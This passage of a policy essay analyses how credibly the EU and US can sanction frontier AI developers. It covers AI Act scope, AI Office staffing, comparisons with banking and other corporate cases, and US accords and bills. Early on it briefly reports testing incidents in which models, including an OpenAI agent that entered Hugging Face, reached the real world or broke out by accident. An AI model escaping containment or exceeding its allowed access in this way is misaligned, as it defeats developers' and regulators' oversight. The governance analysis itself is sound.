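A narrower case, over a missing report, might be easier. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to submit a required report about another testing incident in May. Proving that a report is missing takes far less expertise than proving that a risk assessment was careless, though OpenAI could again point out that the duty arose before the Commission had the power to impose fines. Even a small fine would show developers that the Commission checks whether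 they report incidents, but a trivial one might teach them that failing to report has little consequence.

### The dispute over research

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover the two incidents, because both happened during testing. The Act's scope clause, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. A separate exclusion covers models developed and used solely for scientific research.

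Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that there is no clear consensus on how it applies to models still in testing. The third item in Article 93 supports this reading, because a company cannot withdraw or recall something it has not released.

The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. This view has some support in the requirement that developers notify the Commission when they know they are developing a model above the threshold, which can be well before anyone can buy it. Assessing systemic risk would also be much less useful if a developer could wait until the day of release to start.

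Article 2(8) has its own exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The models did reach the real world, but a model that breaks out by accident hardly fits that definition. A court that accepted the Commission's argument would be stretching the definition, though perhaps in a way legislators would have wanted.

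The facts of the OpenAI incident may matter more than the definition. Roll Call reports that the agent which entered Hugging Face combined an existing GPT model with an unreleased one. If the existing model was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI had continuing duties to assess its risks, and it would be odd if those duties stopped whenever staff used the model in a test. Stanciuc also reports that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

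The Commission's position therefore looks fairly strong when it asks a company for information or examines how the company manages a model already on the market. It looks much weaker if the Commission wants to stop work on an unreleased model, even though a hold is easiest to justify at that stage. Legislators could settle the matter by stating that the systemic-risk duties and the power to order safeguards begin with training.

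Focusing narrowly on one model also causes problems after release. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer can say it has shut a model down and moved to another. The developer would then have complied with a withdrawal order without changing the practices that caused the incident. Pandit suggests checking whether companies have kept their promises under the code of practice, and possibly restricting their models' internet access until they fix the safety problems. Such a restriction would reduce the danger directly, and because it would cost far less than a recall, the threat would be more credible.

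### The size of the AI Office

A small staff is responsible for all this work. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the AI Office had more than 140 employees before its enforcement powers began, including over 40 in its safety unit. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

Euractiv asked five developers whether the Commission had contacted them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral. If the safety unit dealt only with those five, it would have

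40 ÷ 5 = 8

people for each. The Federal Reserve used to keep 15 to 20 on each of the largest American bank holding companies, and they did not have to develop tests for a technology that changed every few months. The safety unit also has to cover other developers, write guidance and prepare legal cases.

Christoph reports that the campaign group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That would match the upper end of the number of staff the Federal Reserve assigned to eight banks, although 2030 is a long way off at the present pace of AI research. The Commission can hire outside experts in the meantime, but Christoph warns that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. The Commission has also appointed Professor Abate, who researches the safety and verification of AI systems, as lead scientific adviser (European Commission,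 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

Having a small staff affects which sanctions a supervisor can credibly threaten. Judging hundreds of pages of answers takes far more work than sending the questions, and a withdrawal would require evidence that could survive years of litigation. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use its powers.

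In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check these independently, including reported compute use. Without that ability, the Commission could not enforce a compute limit even if legislators gave it the power to impose one.

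## Sanctions against firms that governments want to succeed

More staff would help the AI Office judge developers' answers, but could not protect it from political leaders who thought a sanction too damaging. The US government wants American AI developers to beat foreign competitors, and the developers know this, so an American supervisor would face even more political pressure.

### How champion status weakens a threat

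A supervisor weighs the harm that a sanction would prevent against its costs, and the cost to the economy is larger when the firm is a national champion. At Anthropic's November 2026 value, for example, a 10 percent fall in its shares would cost investors $175 billion, some of it from ordinary people's pensions. The government may also use the firm's models.

A sanction may also prevent less harm, because some customers will move to a foreign developer that the supervisor cannot inspect, and the country will lose their business while still being exposed to part of the danger.

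The firm can also go over the supervisor's head. The supervisor may be quite willing to act, but the firm will also ask whether a president or minister would let the order stand:

credibility = chance of an order × chance that politicians leave it in place

Take the developer that gains 100 days by releasing an untested model, and assume that the supervisor is certain to find out. If the developer sees an 80 percent chance of an order, a hold has to last more than 125 days to deter it. If it also thinks that an order has only a 40 percent chance of surviving the politicians, credibility falls to 32 percent, and the hold has to last more than

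100 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 313 days

A supervisor with weak political support therefore needs a harsher sanction, which is even harder to defend to politicians.

### HSBC

In December 2012 HSBC, Britain's largest bank, admitted that its poor controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million through its American business. It had also handled payments for countries under American sanctions. The US Justice Department agreed not to prosecute if the bank paid $1.92 billion and accepted an outside monitor for five years. The payment equalled about five weeks of HSBC's pre-tax profit, which was $20.6 billion that year.

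In July 2016, Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee published *Too Big to Jail*, a report on the decision not to prosecute HSBC. Using internal Treasury records, they found that the Justice Department's money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecution and that its leaders had overruled them. HSBC could have lost its licence to operate in the United States if convicted, and officials feared the effect on the financial system. George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, had warned the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury of that danger in a letter in September 2012. The report comes from political opponents of the administration it criticises, but the attorney general, Eric Holder, also told senators in 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, though he later said people had misunderstood him.

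A case two years later suggests that the officials had more freedom to act than they thought. BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, faced charges over payments for Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and President François Hollande wrote to President Obama on its behalf. BNP still had to plead guilty. It paid almost $9 billion and lost the right to clear some kinds of dollar payment for a year, but American regulators let it keep its licences, and it survived. The prosecution was less risky because the euro crisis had eased by then, but the prosecutors had also found a way to convict a bank without closing it.

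### Samsung

South Korea punished the head of its most important company, then undid part of the punishment. In January 2021 a Seoul court sentenced Lee Jae-yong, who led Samsung, to two and a half years in prison for bribery involving the country's former president. He was released on parole that August, after about a year and a half in prison over two periods, but the law still restricted him from working at the company for five years.

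President Yoon Suk Yeol pardoned Lee in August 2022, which ended the restriction. The government said it wanted business leaders to help the country out of an economic crisis. Polls showed that most South Koreans supported the pardon. Samsung Electronics made Lee its executive chairman in October. His father, who led the company before him, had received two presidential pardons.

A government could reverse a removal order against a founder in the same way. The order works only while the government prefers to keep the founder out of the company, and that preference may change in the next recession. Lee went to prison before he was pardoned, so he did not escape punishment, but the pardon suggests that the leader of a national champion can give less weight to the later years of a long ban.

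### Ant Group

China's government went much further against Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay. Ant was close to completing a share sale worth about $34 billion, which would have been the largest ever at the time. On 24 October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech accusing financial regulators of stifling innovation. On 2 November the regulators summoned him and two executives, and published draft rules for online lenders. The Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to start.

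The draft rules resembled a capital requirement. An online lender would have to supply at least 30 percent of the money for loans it made jointly with banks. Ant kept only about 2 percent of the loans it arranged on its own books. If the rule had covered its whole loan book of about 2.1 trillion yuan, Ant would have had to fund an extra

(0.30 − 0.02) × 2.1 trillion ≈ 590 billion yuan

or close to $90 billion.

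The sale never took place, and in April 2021 the central bank made Ant agree to become a financial holding company under its supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and a fine of 7.1 billion yuan (about $1 billion) largely ended the case that July. The same month, Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020.

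The regulators had reason to be concerned, because banks carried almost all the risk of Ant's lending. But press reports said President Xi Jinping had personally ordered the halt after Ma's speech, so other Chinese founders may have learned to avoid criticising regulators rather than to lend carefully. The government later tried to win entrepreneurs back, and Xi invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025.

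### Why one threat held and others gave way

The simplest explanation is that China's leaders backed the regulators, and Ma had no independent court or opposition party to turn to. In Washington and Seoul, the people who made the final decision put the economy first.

The sanctions also differed in kind. Halting Ant's share sale stopped something that had not happened yet, and Alipay kept working for its users. Foreign companies could not easily take those users, because Ant did most of its business in China. Prosecutors in the HSBC case, by contrast, thought they were choosing between a settlement and a possible banking crisis. The Ant case therefore supports acting before a release.

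The number of champions a country has may also matter. South Korea has only one Samsung, while the United States has several leading AI developers and would still have the others if it held one back. Boeing is America's only maker of large airliners, and its home regulator grounded the 737 MAX later than many foreign regulators did. These few cases come from very different countries, so they can suggest reasons but can't show how much each one matters.

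### American retaliation against European enforcement

A government can also protect its champion from supervisors abroad. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose taxes, fines or regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. That August he also threatened to restrict exports of American chips to such countries.

| European decision | American pressure | Effect on the decision |
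|---|---|---|
| Fines on Apple and Meta, April 2025 | The February memorandum, with trade talks under way | About three weeks later than the Commission's target |
| Fine on Google over advertising technology, September 2025 | The August threats | Four days late, after the EU's trade commissioner objected |
| Fine on X, December 2025 | Threats against named European companies and visa bans, both after the decision | None visible |

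The American government imposed the visa bans on 23 December 2025. They covered Thierry Breton, who had overseen the EU's digital rules as a commissioner, and four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Because of such bans, an official deciding whether to fine an American company now has to consider whether doing so might later keep them from visiting family or working in the United States.

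The threats clearly affected the timing of decisions, but it is harder to tell whether they softened any. The fines on Apple and Meta were a small fraction of the legal maximum, and press reports beforehand listed the wish to avoid American retaliation and the short time the companies had been in breach among the reasons. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems too, but European companies had asked for the delay, and the technical standards were not ready. The Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on time.

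The Commission kept enforcing its rules in 2026, fining Google again and questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their testing incidents. However, the pressure may have had the most effect in cases the Commission decided not to open, and outsiders cannot count those.

Canada dropped its digital services tax entirely in June 2025, days after Trump broke off trade talks over it and just before the first payments were due. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, so its position was much weaker than the EU's. Smaller countries that try to sanction an American AI developer could expect similar treatment.

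### The accord and the blocked bill

The American government's policy towards its AI developers has moved back and forth. Its AI plan of July 2025 described "a race to achieve global dominance" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*) and favoured leaving companies alone. By May 2026 the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). By then Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public on safety grounds.

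The executive order that followed in June only asked companies to cooperate. Trump had refused to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks earlier because he worried that it would stifle innovation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the only substantive difference was how long the government would have to examine a model before its release, which the rejected draft had set at 90 days. Binding rules would have to come from Congress (NPR, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

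On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead and policing themselves. The companies promised internal controls, staff with enough authority to apply them, outside evaluation, and a board committee to review the results. When reporters asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that the announcement included no means of enforcing it.

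In the Senate, the Democrat Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would have given a new safety board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release. A single objection blocks such a request, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

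The Senate therefore never voted on Warner's proposal, and the objection does not show that a majority opposed it. Cruz's own talks with senators of both parties were also making little progress. Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiators might not introduce a bill before the November elections.

The accord has some merits. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it leaves other questions unanswered. Progress has also been quick. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum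 internal standards by the end of January. By contrast, most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a strong bill that House members published in draft around the start of December, would take effect only after 18 months.

The promises resemble those that Commonwealth Bank made to APRA, but APRA could take the bank to court and kept a capital add-on in place while the bank carried them out. Nobody can do either to a company that breaks the accord. Stan notes that the auditors also have no deadline. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups warned the Senate that voluntary openness would fall short without binding standards set by the government rather than the companies.

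The government may have more power over releases than its own order suggests. One of the new bills would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, developers already treat official approval as necessary. But they can hardly plan around it, and outsiders cannot judge it, because the White House decided to share its review framework only with participating companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune.

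### Punishing a champion for another reason

The US government had meanwhile shown that it could hurt a national champion when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep a supplier's products out of sensitive defence work. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

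On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to a November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

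The government had some reason to worry about a supplier that might limit how the army uses its product in wartime. But Anthropic got into trouble for insisting on limits that it considered a matter of safety, not for careless testing or weak security. Four days after the ruling, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had lunch with Trump at the White House and signed the accord.

The designation shows that a government that wants a company to succeed may still be ready to hurt it. This does not make safety sanctions more believable, because a sanction encourages care only if a careless firm is more likely to receive it than a careful one:

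value of taking care = cost of the sanction × (chance if careless − chance if careful)

Suppose that a sanction costs $4 billion, and that a developer sees a 30 percent chance of it after skipping its safety tests. If running the tests reduces the chance to zero, they are worth $1.2 billion to the developer. If the government might impose the same sanction for a political reason, so that even a careful developer faces a 25 percent chance, the tests are worth only

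$4 billion × (0.30 − 0.25) = $200 million

The developer fears the government equally in both cases, but in the second it will spend its effort on staying in the government's favour. If the government punishes a company for limiting how customers use a model, the difference could even become negative.

The designation also had a limited effect, at least on investors. Anthropic completed its record share sale less than two months after losing in the appeals court.

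### The race argument

Cruz's appeal to competition with China is the most common argument against holding back an American developer. If the developer stops, a foreign rival continues, and the world may get an equally dangerous model from a less careful company under a hostile government. A country that holds back its developer would also lose the military and economic benefits of having the best AI.

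The argument is strongest when most of the activity simply moves elsewhere. In the earlier example, the untested model carried an expected harm of $1 billion. Suppose that a hold sends half of its use to a foreign model that is twice as dangerous. The hold then avoids

$1 billion − 0.5 × $2 billion = 0

and the supervisor has gained nothing. If only a tenth of the use goes to that model and the rest goes to safe ones, the hold still avoids $800 million of harm.

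The effect of a delay also depends on its length. If American developers were six months ahead, a 20-day hold on one of them would use up about a ninth of that developer's lead and none of the others'. A year-long hold would use up all of it. The race argument is therefore much stronger against a long hold or a deep compute limit than against the short, adjustable sanctions that most resemble a capital add-on.

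A government could apply the same restriction to every domestic developer, so that none fell behind a domestic competitor. The SAFE AI Act would allow this by letting the government's testing centre limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. But a common limit puts no extra pressure on the worst-run developer, since it restricts careful developers equally. A supervisor could add that pressure by also setting a tighter limit for any developer with serious unfixed failings, though neither limit would apply to developers abroad.

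If a government worries that sanctions will put its AI firms behind foreign rivals, the natural answer is to agree on common rules with other states, and bank capital rules are a good precedent. In the 1980s American banks complained that higher capital requirements would leave them at a disadvantage against Japanese banks, which held much less capital. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard, which they could have applied to foreign banks in New York and London. Japanese banks needed access to these two financial centres, the world's largest, and the next year Japan and other countries joined the United States and Britain in the Basel Accord, which set an international minimum of 8 percent. The United States has similar leverage over most countries through its market and its chips, but less over China, which it already denies the best chips.

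In November 2026 a group of governments issued the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published. They accepted that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. This admission is useful, but a diplomatic statement gives no supervisor the power to act. A binding agreement would also need a way to check computing power in other countries, and the available methods still have a large margin of error.

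Some of the developers have asked for a slower pace. Amodei was the most prominent in September 2026, and several other company leaders who signed the accord had joined the calls, according to Duball. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate one another.

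These calls for a slowdown weaken the claim that any restraint would betray the national interest, because they come from the people running the race. But they are poor evidence that a developer would accept a sanction on itself alone. A company that is ahead loses little from a general slowdown, which would help preserve its lead. And even Amodei said after the White House meeting that the goal was to "win safely".

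### Protecting the supervisor

A law can make it harder for politicians to rescue a firm quietly, even if they don't care about safety. American bank law does this with automatic triggers. In 1987 five senators met regulators who were examining Lincoln Savings, a lender whose owner, Charles Keating, had raised money for their campaigns. Lincoln stayed open for two more years, and its failure cost taxpayers more than $3 billion. After many similar failures, Congress passed a law in 1991 that requires supervisors to restrict a bank's growth and dividends when its capital falls below set levels, and normally to close it within 90 days if its capital almost runs out.

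An AI law could make sanctions automatic when certain easily established facts occur. If a developer failed to report an incident or refused the supervisor access to a model, its next release would be put on hold until it complied. A politician who wanted to help the developer would have to change the law or grant an exemption in public. If this raised the chance developers saw of a hold being enforced from 50 to 90 percent, the hold needed to deter them from seeking a 100-day head start would fall from 200 days to about 111, and users would also have a much shorter wait for the release.

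Automatic triggers can force a supervisor to act when no one is in danger or when a firm has made an honest mistake. They can also come too late. Congress's audit office found in 2011 that the triggers for banks had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis, because capital tends to fall only after a bank is in trouble. No single fact could serve as a trigger for poor safety culture, so a supervisor would still need discretion in the kinds of cases where APRA uses its add-ons.

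Discretion is safer with officials whom a president or minister cannot easily dismiss. The United States has no such arrangement for AI. Its testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The AI Office has a milder version of this problem because it is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington. The EU's bank supervisor, the European Central Bank, has its independence written into a treaty.

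Statutory independence may protect a supervisor less than it appears to. By law, a president may dismiss the FTC's commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025 without alleging any of these. The Supreme Court let one of the dismissals take effect that September, before deciding whether it was lawful. Independence also weakens democratic control, since voters cannot remove officials who use great power badly. An independent AI supervisor might also find it harder to get secrets from intelligence agencies.

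A levy on developers would stop a legislature from starving the supervisor of money to please a champion. It would be cheap. A staff of 160 costing $500,000 each would need

160 × $500,000 = $80 million a year

and Anthropic alone spends more than that on computing power in a day. But a supervisor that lives on fees from a few companies may become afraid of losing one. Washington Mutual, a large American lender, paid 12 to 15 percent of the budget of its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which treated it gently until it failed in 2008. Congress later abolished the agency. An AI law could avoid this by making the levy compulsory for anyone who sells frontier models in the country, so that a developer could not take its fees to a friendlier supervisor. A legislature can still cut a levy, as Congress did in 2025 when it almost halved the maximum funding of the Consumer Financial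 Protection Bureau, which the Federal Reserve pays for.

A law could require an AI supervisor to explain within a fixed time why it had imposed, reduced or lifted a sanction, and to publish any approach from a minister about a particular firm. This would expose both political pressure and a supervisor that gave in to it. The public did not learn how HSBC had avoided prosecution until more than three years later, and then only because a congressional committee had demanded the records. Osborne might have written a more careful letter, or none, if he had expected it to be published that month. Some reasons would have to stay secret because they would show criminals how to misuse a model or reveal a developer's methods to its rivals. The supervisor could give the full version to a court or a legislative committee, but any such exception could also be used to hide a political decision.

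Courts could protect firms from a supervisor acting out of spite or on political orders, which would also make honest sanctions less suspect. Cruz's wish for independent judges is reasonable here, whatever his motive. But judges tend to defer to governments on national security, as the appeals court majority did over Anthropic, and few know much about AI. Litigation is also slow. If a hold lapsed whenever a firm appealed, a rich developer could sell its model for years during the case. A law could keep the hold in force during an appeal and require a court to rule within, say, 30 days. A developer that won would still have lost up to a month of sales, and a court ruling that quickly would sometimes make mistakes.
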